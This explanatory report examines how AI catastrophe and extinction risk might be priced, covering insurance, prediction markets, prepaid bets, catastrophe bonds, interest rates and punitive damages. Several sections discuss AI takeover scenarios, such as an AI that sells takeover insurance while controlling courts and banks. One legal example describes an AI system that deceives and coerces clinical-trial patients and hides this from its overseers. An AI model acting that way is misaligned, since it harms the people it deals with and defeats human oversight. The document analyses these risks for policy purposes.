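An insurer needs to know what it has promised to pay for and when it must pay. A coup might have a clear date, but if control slipped away gradually between 2030 and 2060, a policy that paid "if humanity loses control during 2035" would be nearly impossible to settle. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it.

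An insurer could use a number as the trigger instead, as parametric policies do for earthquakes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several that governments might track, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point for measuring how far they still serve people.

Suppose a policy pays when workers' share of GDP drops below 30 per cent. That share measures income from work, which can fall without people losing control, so the policy might pay in a country where citizens own the machines, live well and vote as they always have. It might also fail to pay in a country where people still have jobs but AI systems make every decision that matters.

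A slow decline is also hard to insure against. If the share fell by two points a year from 60 per cent, it would take 15 years to reach the trigger. A one-year policy would cost almost nothing at the start and almost its full limit once the share reached 31 per cent, because everyone would expect the payout by then. A buyer would therefore need to fix the price many years ahead, with an insurer that would still exist and be independent at the end.

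Liability insurance would usually not pay for a gradual loss of control, because no one would owe damages. Such a loss can happen as one company replaces its clerks, another lets software choose its suppliers, and a ministry has an AI system draft its regulations. Kulveit and colleagues stress that it can happen even while every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Courts don't award damages for beating a competitor or buying better software. Weil calls such harms legally noncompensable. A legislature could create a claim for them, but the victims would be losing influence over that legislature.

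Even if people had a claim, they might have trouble pursuing it. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the law, it could become too complicated for people to use without AI help. A claimant might then depend on one AI system to find out whether she was entitled to anything, and on another to decide the case.

### Buying the policy from the winner

The winners of an AI takeover would be the "natural counterparties" for insurance against it, according to *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, a September 2026 article in Hindustan Times. The newspaper did not name an original publisher. The article may come from The Economist, whose *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* Hindustan Times had reprinted earlier, but that is only a guess.

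The article considers a takeover in which humans are "subjugated or sidelined". The AI systems would survive and be rich, so they could pay. The article adds that a superintelligence would be hard to negotiate with and would probably read the contract terms closely.

This would solve the problem of finding a solvent payer but make enforcement harder, because the debtor would also be the government. A policyholder who sued a victorious AI system would be asking a court that the system controlled, or could control, to rule against it.

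The price of a takeover policy may also be a poor guide to the risk. Suppose an AI system could legally sell policies, as it might if lawmakers adopted Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue. It offers to pay $100,000 if it takes over during the year. Unlike a fire insurer, the seller decides whether the insured event happens, and it knows far more than the buyer about its own plans. If it meant to pay, it would charge at least its expected payout, so a high quote would be a warning that takeover was likely. If it meant to take over and keep the money, it would sell at any price above its costs, just as an insurer could with an extinction policy. The lowest quotes would therefore tend to come from the sellers least likely to pay.

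A deposit would help only a little. The AI system could place $100,000 with a bank before selling the policy, but after the takeover it would control the bank too. The prospect of losing $100,000, or even $100 billion, would also do little to discourage a system that expected to gain control of the whole economy.

### Why the guess about enforcement matters most

The formula for a regional collapse carries over, with its last factor split in two:

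Fair premium = chance of disempowerment × promised sum × chance that the claim is enforced × share of the sum that the payer can afford

The table gives the result for a $100,000 policy when the payer can afford 80 per cent of what it owes. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that the claim is enforced | Fair premium if the yearly chance of disempowerment is 0.1% | Fair premium if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
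| 0.1% | $0.08 | $0.80 |
| 1% | $0.80 | $8 |
| 10% | $8 | $80 |
| 90% | $72 | $720 |

If the payer could afford the full amount instead of 80 per cent, each figure would rise by only a quarter. Two underwriters who disagreed tenfold about the chance of disempowerment would have premiums ten times apart. If they held the extreme views on enforcement, their premiums would be 900 times apart. Forecasters at least publish probabilities of disempowerment, uncertain as they are, but nobody has any record of how AI rulers treat insurance claims.

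A premium of $8 could mean a 0.1 per cent chance of disempowerment with one claim in ten enforced, or a 1 per cent chance with one in 100 enforced.

The premium passes the test for a quoted figure, since it would rise in proportion to the chance of disempowerment if nothing else changed. In practice, enforcement would probably become less likely, because AI systems better able to take over would also be better able to ignore a court. If the chance of disempowerment doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent while the chance of enforcement fell from 10 to 2 per cent, the fair premium would fall from $8 to $3.20.

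### Whether AI-run economies would respect human property

The chance of enforcement depends largely on whether powerful AI systems would have reasons to leave human property alone. The best case that they would is Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi notes that 49 American states could amend the constitution, take Alaska's wealth (roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property), and win the civil war that might follow. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. His evidence includes the Bolsheviks' attempt to do without private trade between 1918 and 1921, which ended in economic disaster and a retreat.

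AI systems that owned property would face the same worry, because if a coalition of them robbed humans, the others might later rob any member. On this argument, they would hold back even if people had no useful work to offer and lived entirely off their investments. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi said that a right to wages for AI systems would also give companies a stronger commercial reason to align them, meaning to make their goals match what people want.

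Assadi says his argument fails if a single AI system outgrows everyone else, because it would have no partners to frighten. It also fails if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need general rules about property. He therefore relies on a slow transition in which many different AI systems join existing companies and markets. In an essay last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI systems improving their own software, at 5 to 10 per cent.

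The best argument on the other side holds even if AI systems obey every law. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could bid up the price of land and energy until human incomes no longer covered them, so people could lose out even if they kept all their property. AI salespeople far more persuasive than any human could also talk owners into bad bargains. Even if an honest court enforced a $100,000 claim in full, the money might then cover only a few weeks of rent.

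Critics can also accept that AI systems would want secure property among themselves but deny that humans would be included. Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world into groups don't lead to war, and that mixed coalitions of people and AI systems are at least as natural as one species against the other. He adds that people could make a split between the species more likely by treating AI systems as slaves.

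Assadi's historical cases are mixed. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948. In Tasmania, colonists shared no law with the native people, found no authorities to negotiate with, and destroyed the population. The American government broke treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Assadi counts this as a harmful mistake because other tribes then distrusted American offers. But non-Indian Americans went on buying and selling land with confidence, so the distrust did not spread to the people whose confidence the economy depended on.

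Assadi's argument gives some reason to expect enforcement if many AI systems gain power slowly, but almost no reason to expect it if one system gains power quickly. An underwriter who didn't know which would happen would have to be uncertain about most of the table.

### Holocaust-era policies

A group that loses its political standing can lose its insurance claims even while insurers and courts keep operating, as Jews did in Nazi Germany. In the pogrom of November 1938, mobs wrecked Jewish shops, homes and synagogues. The government ordered the Jewish owners of businesses and homes to repair the damage at their own expense and confiscated the insurance claims of those who were German citizens. In November 1941, a decree took citizenship and property from Jews living outside Germany, including those the regime had deported, and required anyone who owed them money to report the debt. Insurers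 handed the value of many life policies to the state.

Most of what an insurance payment needs was in place. The losses were provable, the insurers were solvent, the courts were working, and many of the policyholders were still alive. But the state had taken over the policyholders' legal right to be paid.

Confiscation can break the link, which held in the earlier cases, between what an insurer pays and what its customer receives. Suppose an insurer promises $100,000 on a death with a 1 per cent chance of happening and would certainly pay, but nine times in ten a new ruler would seize the payment. The fair premium is still $1,000, because the insurer pays either way, but the family can expect to receive only $100 on average. The premium can therefore be an accurate price for the insured event and a poor guide to what the policy is worth to the buyer.

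The persecuted families had to wait for outside powers to act. The Allies defeated the regime and introduced restitution laws in the western occupation zones, and West Germany later paid some compensation. Many claims still failed, often because families had lost their papers or because communist governments in eastern Europe had nationalised the insurers. In 1998, under pressure from lawsuits and American insurance regulators, several large European insurers joined the international commission on unpaid policies. The commission accepted weaker proof than a court would, and by the time it closed in 2007 it had offered about $306 million to some 48,000 people.

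Even this partial and very late payment depended on countries that the Nazis had not controlled. A small group that used AI to rule one country might likewise face pressure from abroad, and a policy with a foreign insurer might remain in force. Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to be global and permanent, so policyholders would have no foreign court or regulator to turn to.

The German case also counts against Assadi's claim that robbing one group makes everyone else afraid. The regime spent years taking Jewish property while other Germans went on investing, trading and buying insurance. Assadi cites the pastor Martin Niemöller as someone who learned that such seizures spread. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and became a dissident when the regime turned on members of his own congregation. But too few people drew that lesson to stop the seizures. Assadi answers that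 wars of extermination usually involve an irrational ideology, which is not what people who worry about AI mostly fear. That distinction is reasonable, but the seizures also enriched the state and many of its supporters, and such gains would attract a rational thief too.

### Replacing wages and savings

If people survived but lost control of their society, money could replace some of what they lost. A worker who lost her job could live on a large enough payment, so she may want insurance against that loss. But a payment would not make her vote matter again, and people cannot buy a substitute for control over their society. In relative disempowerment, they might lose that control while their incomes rose, in which case a policy against lost income would pay nothing.

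One proposal for replacing income is insurance against lost work. Wage insurance pays workers who lose a job part of the gap between their old and new pay. The United States has offered a version to older workers who lost jobs to imports. Such insurance works while most people keep their jobs. Suppose 100 workers earn $50,000 each and insure half their pay. If five lose their jobs, the other 95 can cover the cost for about $1,300 each. If 60 lose their jobs, the remaining 40 would have to pay $37,500 each.

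After widespread automation, the money would have to come from whoever owned the machines. The Economist describes a distant possibility that income will go mostly or entirely to owners of capital, which is why people in Silicon Valley talk about a universal basic income. Kulveit and colleagues object that such payments shift the problem to the state. A government that no longer depends on its citizens for taxes, and instead hands them the proceeds of AI, has leverage over them. People could then rely on a promise to replace lost wages only as far as they could still influence that government.

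People can also buy shares in AI companies, so that they own part of what replaces them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think full automation would probably leave most wealth with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, a piece about investing for people worried about AI, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) recalled that the advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia".

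*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models how such a hedge would affect share prices. Andrew Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, writing in his own name. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, in which Chen warns that one of its three formal results is incorrect as written. The share price results don't rely on that one, which concerns whether households would block AI development.

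The model has a small yearly chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. When one occurs, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 per cent, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous level. Investors pay extra for AI shares because these dividends grow just when the household is poorer and needs money most. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 per cent and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares 13.3 times.

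The hedge is incomplete because founders and early investors hold much of the valuable equity, and some of the companies that will displace workers don't exist yet. It is also too expensive for people with little besides their wages. On the model's figures, a worker who expected to lose $15,000 a year would need about $180,000 of AI shares, already paying her about $6,800 a year.

Chen's model therefore also includes a tax on the AI owners. In a more extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so it consumes half as much as before. If the government took 30 per cent of the AI owners' consumption, wasted more than a quarter of it and gave the household the rest, the household would end up with 3.5 times its original consumption. The model assumes that the government can collect the tax and wants to hand it over, which disempowerment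 puts in doubt.

In Chen's model, a higher risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares held as a hedge, because they pay nothing after extinction. If one singularity in five killed everyone, the shares would cost 20.5 times their dividend instead of 26.5, even with the same yearly chance of a singularity.

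## Looking for a price in bets, bonds and interest rates

Like AI shares, other promises of future money might change in price if extinction became more likely. Whether these prices reveal the chance of extinction depends on who pays whom, and when.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. People usually read a price of 10 cents as a 10 per cent chance that the event will happen. Most markets also sell the opposite contract, and the two together are worth about $1 because exactly one will pay.

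Suppose a "Yes" contract pays $1 if every human is dead by the end of 2030, and a "No" contract pays $1 otherwise. A trader certain that humanity was about to die out would gain nothing by holding Yes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in a footnote to *Existential Risks* that "only a fool would bet on human extinction," since the bettor has no chance of being paid whether he wins or loses.

The No contract does pay living people, but its price doesn't depend on the chance of extinction either. Suppose a safe government bond that pays $1 on the same date costs 92 cents. The bond and the contract both pay $1 if people survive, and neither is any use if they don't. A trader should therefore pay about 92 cents for No, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) state the general rule that when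 two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in the futures where money still has a use.

A No contract pays a dollar if humanity survives to a set date. If somebody who wanted her money early sold one for 92 cents, a website that converts prices into probabilities would show an 8 per cent chance of extinction, but the 8 cents would be about four years' interest at 2 per cent for the buyer.

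A "yes" contract in a prediction market on human extinction might trade above zero if its buyers hoped to resell it to someone more frightened. Its price would then depend on guesses about other traders' fears, and whoever held the contract last would get nothing.

### Bets paid in advance

A bet on extinction makes more sense if the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money while the world lasts, and pays back a larger sum if it doesn't end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a version in 2007. Someone who expected the apocalypse in 2030 would pay an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020 to someone who expected it in 2020. If the world was still there in 2020, the second person would pay the first two ounces a year until 2030.

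Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such bets would reveal when people expected the world to end. The economist Robin Hanson objected, and Yudkowsky conceded, that it would only reproduce interest rates, because an ounce now for two in ten years is a loan at about 7.2 per cent a year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky later made a prepaid bet anyway, with the economist Bryan Caplan, who set out its terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017). Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. The debt and the claim pass to heirs, though Yudkowsky's heir must pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

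The bet has a break-even probability, the chance of extinction at which its two sides are worth the same. Let q be the chance of extinction before 2030, and d the rate at which somebody discounts later money on the assumption that people survive. Over 13 years:

$100 = (1 − q) × $200 ÷ (1 + d)¹³

| Discount rate, after inflation | Value today of a certain $200 in 2030 | Break-even chance of extinction |
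|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% |
| 2% | about $155 | about 35% |
| 5% | about $106 | about 6% |

At a discount rate of 5.5 per cent, the break-even chance is almost zero, because $100 would grow to $200 by 2030 without any bet. The same two payments can therefore imply anything from a 50 per cent risk to almost none, depending on a discount rate that outsiders cannot observe.

The optimist's decision also depends on whether he trusts the pessimist to repay. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, an optimist who was sure of being repaid if humanity survived would do better to lend the money than to spend it as long as he put the chance of extinction below 35 per cent. If he thought the pessimist had only an 80 per cent chance of repaying in that case, the limit would drop to 19 per cent. If someone refused to lend because he doubted the borrower, an observer could mistake that for fear of extinction.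 A deposit would solve the problem of trust but defeat the purpose of the bet, because a pessimist who had to lock up $200 would have less to spend before the extinction he expected.

The result also depends on how much the pessimist needs the money now. If each dollar now does him 1.3 times as much good as the discount rate alone would imply, perhaps because he is short of cash this year, he should accept the bet once he puts the chance of extinction at 16 per cent, rather than 35. According to the bet's terms, Yudkowsky also accepted because he strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

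Even with the right discount rate, the table applies only to people choosing between the bet and spending. Caplan compared the bet with saving, and called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". If he had bought inflation-linked bonds paying 2 per cent, he would have about $129 in 2030, in today's terms, instead of the $200 from the bet. Extinction would make both the bonds and the bet worthless, so once he had decided to save the $100, the bet was the better choice even if he thought extinction 90 per cent likely.

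Somebody who could borrow elsewhere at 4 per cent after inflation would owe about $167 in 2030, and extinction would cancel that debt too. So a pessimist with access to cheap credit should turn down Caplan's terms, however much he fears extinction.

The bet's wording covers only an end of the world caused by AI, but its price has to reflect the risk from every cause. If a nuclear war killed everyone, Yudkowsky would formally owe $200, but nobody would be alive to collect it. Caplan noticed this and said he would happily have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

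*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) announced Caplan's second bet, with Greg Colburn. Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Doubling the money in under four years is equivalent to interest of about 20 per cent a year. The discount rate matters less over such a short period. Colburn would break even if the chance of the world ending before 2030 were about 46 per cent at a discount rate of 2 per cent, or about 39 per cent at 5 per cent. His acceptance is therefore better evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's was, although $250 is little enough that someone might risk it to make a point.

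Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy his last years. This is some evidence that pessimists don't fully act on their stated beliefs. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent also has, by their own estimate, a 50 per cent chance of being alive and deep in debt, and banks lend large sums only to people who look likely to repay.

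The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related challenge, according to Hindustan Times. If the pessimists are right, signs of doom should move markets before the disaster, so the pessimists could profit early and gain credibility. But such a trade pays only if other investors become frightened in time. A pessimist who was right about a sudden extinction would earn nothing. Investors who spot a pricing error normally profit by trading against it, which corrects the price, but here that incentive is weak.

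### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond put the full payout in trust at the start. The organisation buying protection pays them a yearly coupon, which works like a premium. If no defined disaster happens, the investors also get their money back when the bond ends.

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose bonds of this kind for AI disasters. Payouts might depend on the damages a court awards, on total AI losses across the industry, or on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a stated amount of resources. They guess that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that because the risk is new and hard to model, making the coupon 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500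 million of cover.

A traded AI bond would give outsiders new information, because its yield would reflect how likely investors think the defined disasters are, but it would be difficult to work out that probability from the yield. Under Reti and Weil's formula, a coupon of 12 per cent fits an expected loss of 1.7 per cent a year if investors want six times the expected loss on top, and 4 per cent if they want only twice the expected loss on top. Investors might also demand more because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time. Independent assessors' scores of each developer's safety, rather than trading, would determine part of the coupon.

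Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators assume. A lack of buyers might equally mean that investors didn't trust the trigger.

Extinction drops out of the yield in the same way as it drops out of the No contract. Take a one-year bond of $100, and suppose that, if people survive, there is a 2 per cent chance that investors lose everything. A safe government bond pays $103. Investors who care only about the average result will want a total payment x such that

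(1 − q) × 98% × x = (1 − q) × $103

The chance that people survive, (1 − q), appears on both sides and cancels, so x is about $105.10 whatever the chance of extinction. Investors need no extra compensation for losing money they couldn't have spent after an extinction. The developer wouldn't benefit from the trust's money then either, so it has no reason to pay more. One reader replied to Reti and Weil that in the catastrophes people worry about there will be "no courts, no measurement, no industry".

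A bond with a trigger based on a measurable event might release the money shortly before an extinction, while people were still alive. The yield would then reflect the chance of that event. If investors believed that extinction would follow within days, they would want less compensation for the risk of losing their money, since the loss would affect them only briefly.

The calculation took the $103 on the safe bond as given. If extinction affects any bond's price, it must do so through the ordinary rate of interest, which that $103 reflects.

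### Why extinction should raise interest rates

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. If everybody expected extinction, lenders would want more interest and people would want to borrow more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to destroy humanity.

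They begin with a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ (sigma) is how willing people are to shift consumption between years. The risk of extinction adds to ρ, since later consumption is worth less if it may never happen. With ρ and g both at 1 per cent and σ at 1, r is 2 per cent.

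A yearly chance of extinction q raises it according to

1 + new rate = (1 + old rate) ÷ (1 − q)

| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance over 30 years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.1% | about 3% | 2.1% |
| 1% | about 26% | 3.0% |
| 10% | about 96% | 13.3% |

A 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to interest rates. If the yearly chance rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 and nothing else changed, rates would rise by about 11 points. In theory, then, interest rates respond to the probability of extinction, while the premium for extinction insurance does not.

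But faster expected growth can raise the rate too. In the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, an extra point of expected growth also takes it from 2 to 3 per cent, because people who expect to be richer later save less now. If AI pushed growth to 30 per cent a year, the rate would be 31 per cent. Chow and colleagues wanted to forecast the arrival of powerful AI, so they could use a rise in rates from either growth or extinction risk, but anyone trying to price extinction needs to separate the two.

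The risk of disasters that people survive pushes interest rates down instead. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), Barro used cases such as the world wars and the Great Depression to estimate how often economies collapse. He found that the possibility of such collapses helps explain why safe interest rates are low and why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. A bond that still pays when its owner has become poor is especially valuable, so people accept less interest on it.

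Suppose a dollar does four times as much good for someone whose spending has halved, and bonds keep paying after a disaster. If the interest rate starts at 2 per cent, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's spending lowers it to about −1 per cent. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction alone raises it from 2 to 3 per cent. With both risks, the rate is about zero.

This also means that interest rates cannot set an upper limit on the chance of extinction. At the end of 2022, the real rate on ten-year American government bonds was 1.6 per cent. Under the plain Ramsey rule, the yearly chance of extinction could not be above 1.6 per cent unless people expected to grow poorer or preferred later consumption to earlier. If people also fear disasters they would survive, the same rate could be consistent with a much higher chance of extinction.

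Comparing shares with bonds doesn't isolate the risk of extinction either. Chow and colleagues point out that the disasters in Barro's model hurt shares more than bonds, whereas extinction would make the return on both −100 per cent.

### The evidence on interest rates

Most of Chow and colleagues' own evidence concerns growth. They used inflation-linked bonds from countries including the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and forecasts of growth and inflation from a survey covering 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates were typically about half a point higher. In their tables, expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

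The evidence on the risk of death comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more when a new AIDS treatment gave them longer to live, and when researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the first step of the argument, that people who expect to die sooner save less. They may understate the effect of extinction, since a dying parent can still save for her children.

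Chow and colleagues acknowledge that lower saving by some individuals need not raise interest rates across an economy. The closest parallel to a shared danger is the fear of nuclear war. In their draft, that fear correlated with higher saving among individual Americans but with lower saving when countries were compared. Some people may have saved to get through a nuclear war, since even that would probably leave survivors.

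In a forum post of January 2023, before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Other economists have since given reasons to doubt that interest rates are such a clear signal:

- Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues had already granted that if growth brings new products that keep extra money useful, it may not raise rates. Extinction still would, so in that case a high rate would be a clearer warning.
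- Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which AI automates most work and raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Investors in the model earn far more on shares than on safe bonds, a gap that widens from 6 to over 20 per cent.
- *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes how a race to build up wealth before AI arrives could raise rates without any risk of extinction.

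So the level of interest rates doesn't show how likely investors think extinction is. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

Andrews and Farboodi studied changes in interest rates instead of their level. They compared yields on American government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

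In their simplest model, the fall in bond yields for the average release matches a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or an abundance so great that extra money is useless. The two can't be told apart from bond prices. The same fall in yields would also match a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth.

It would be odd if investors felt safer from extinction each time a laboratory released a better model. If the falls were permanent and added up, 30 releases would have cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by nearly 3 points. That estimate must then have been 3 per cent or more in 2022, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations and say their data cannot settle which is right. AI might move wealth away from the households whose saving sets bond prices,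 or towards rich people who save more of it. It might also improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer.

The pattern may not hold for all models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeated the exercise with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the typical open release, and the combined effect of open and closed releases was hard to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, the simplest model of interest rates would imply either that closed models make extinction less likely and open ones make it more likely, or that investors expect more growth from open models.

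### Share prices

If interest rates rise, share prices should fall, because future dividends are worth less today. A share that pays $4 a year forever is worth $100 to investors who want a 4 per cent return and $80 to those who want 5 per cent. An extra 1 per cent chance of extinction each year could cut its price by a fifth, but so could anything else that made investors want another percentage point of return.

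Chow and colleagues list several reasons why the shares of AI companies are a poor guide. Extinction would make the shares worthless, while AI that did what people wanted might make the companies very profitable. Even then, a government might seize the profits, or a company that isn't on the stock market might earn them. Higher growth could also raise interest rates enough to cancel the effect of higher profits on share prices.

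In Chen's model, with everything else held fixed, the gap between the prices of AI shares and other shares narrows as more singularities end in extinction. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 per cent and one in five kills everyone, the chance of one that people survive is 0.8 per cent. Investors pay less for AI shares as a hedge when they are less likely to benefit from it, so the gap is a price for the 0.8 per cent chance.

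Real share prices also respond to AI dangers that people would survive. According to the Hindustan Times article, fear of AI hacking has helped the security company CrowdStrike, whose shares more than doubled in six months to nearly 200 times its forecast yearly earnings. Its shareholders expect customers to keep paying for protection.

One study cited by Chow and colleagues found that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American companies' share prices fell more if their headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. Investors must have been thinking of a war that destroyed some cities and spared others, because a war that killed everyone would have made every company equally worthless.

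## Setting a charge before anything happens

Neither insurance premiums nor market prices isolate the chance of extinction, so several writers have proposed setting a charge for it directly. An insurer cannot pay anyone after an extinction, but a developer can pay beforehand, while money still buys things. It would owe this advance charge for creating the risk, whether or not the harm ever happened. Most versions begin with the same sum:

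Charge = probability of extinction × value placed on avoiding it

They differ over who supplies the probability, when developers pay and who receives the money.

### Paying everyone at risk

The best-known form of "apocalypse insurance" would make AI developers immediately pay every person whose life they endanger. Supporters compare it to air travel. Each flight over a house has a tiny chance of crashing into it, and the owner might accept that risk for a small payment. Having to make such payments would give an airline a reason to build safer planes. Supporters argue that a developer that endangers people without paying them is taking something that belongs to them.

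For a small risk, the price is easy to work out. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, a person would want about $10 to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death. Paying $10 to each of 8.2 billion people would cost $82 billion.

For a larger risk, some people would accept no sum at all. Suppose a woman rates death at 0 and the best life that any amount of money could buy at 1, and rates her present life at 0.9. Even if a developer offered her unlimited money for accepting a probability p of death, she would agree only if

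(1 − p) × 1 > 0.9

So she would refuse any risk above 10 per cent. Somebody poorer, who rated his present life at 0.7, might accept a risk of up to 30 per cent for enough money. If developers needed everyone's consent, a few comfortable people could stop them from taking a 16 per cent risk. Some supporters would welcome that. A government could override the refusals by fixing the payment and making everybody accept it, but the payment would then no longer reflect what people would agree to.

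Critics also object that a scheme that pays out in advance is not insurance. They are right, because an insurer takes over a customer's loss, and here everyone keeps the risk of dying. The payment is closer to a fee for permission, since a developer that has paid the $82 billion owes nothing more whether or not humanity survives. Supporters agree that the scheme differs from liability insurance in this way.

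A developer might also offer to pay out of its future success. Suppose it expects its AI to create enormous wealth, and plans to keep 10 per cent and give everyone else the rest. It could offer to keep only 9 per cent. By its own forecast, the extra 1 per cent might be worth far more than $82 billion, but the developer would pay nothing today and could carry on as before. If regulators accepted such promises, the most optimistic developers would find it easiest to pay.

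Supporters of charging in advance have not settled how to measure the risk or how to charge for people not yet born. Some have suggested taking the probability of extinction from prediction markets, but the price of a contract that pays if humanity survives does not depend on that probability.

### Charging for near misses in court

Weil would instead collect the money in court, after an accident that people survive. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, sums beyond the plaintiff's own loss, to punish or deter the defendant. Weil would use them to charge developers for risking catastrophes that did not happen.

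In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe too large to insure, with average damage of $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 patients, it would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

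Weil has a general formula for dividing the punitive damages among plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes that no lawsuit could make good, including extinction. For each one, the jury multiplies its probability by its cost.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, which cover the harm that she suffered.
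- CT is the total harm expected from the system that courts could compensate.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving such injuries would also halve that risk, EP is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this measure across all the harms that courts could compensate.

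Weil applies the formula to a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Valuing 8.2 billion lives at $10 million each puts the cost of extinction at $82 quadrillion, so N is $82 billion. Suppose the system's scheduling errors also cost 100 clinics $100,000 each, so CT is $20 million. Preventing deception would reduce the risk of extinction much more than preventing scheduling errors would. With invented values of 1 and 0.2 for EP, EA is 0.6, and the formula gives these results:

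| | Each deceived patient | Each clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages (CP) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of compensable harm (CP ÷ CT) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| EP ÷ EA | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Punitive damages (S) | about $683 million | about $137 million |
| Total for all 100 | about $68.3 billion | about $13.7 billion |

The two totals add up to N, or $82 billion. If the developer fixed only the scheduling errors, it would avoid $10 million in compensatory damages, but the risk of extinction would fall by only about a fifth, so it would still owe the patients about $66 billion. By contrast, an ordinary liability premium can fall when a developer fixes small faults, even if its systems become more likely to kill everyone.

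The jury would have to estimate N, probably after hearing experts for each side. Weil told Filan that jurors should estimate the risk the developer ought to have seen when it trained and released the system. People will have survived by the time of the trial, but jurors should not treat that as proof that the system was safe. The way it failed may, however, show what the developer should have known. Weil thinks jurors can make large errors without distorting the incentive, as long as their estimates are not consistently too high or too low.

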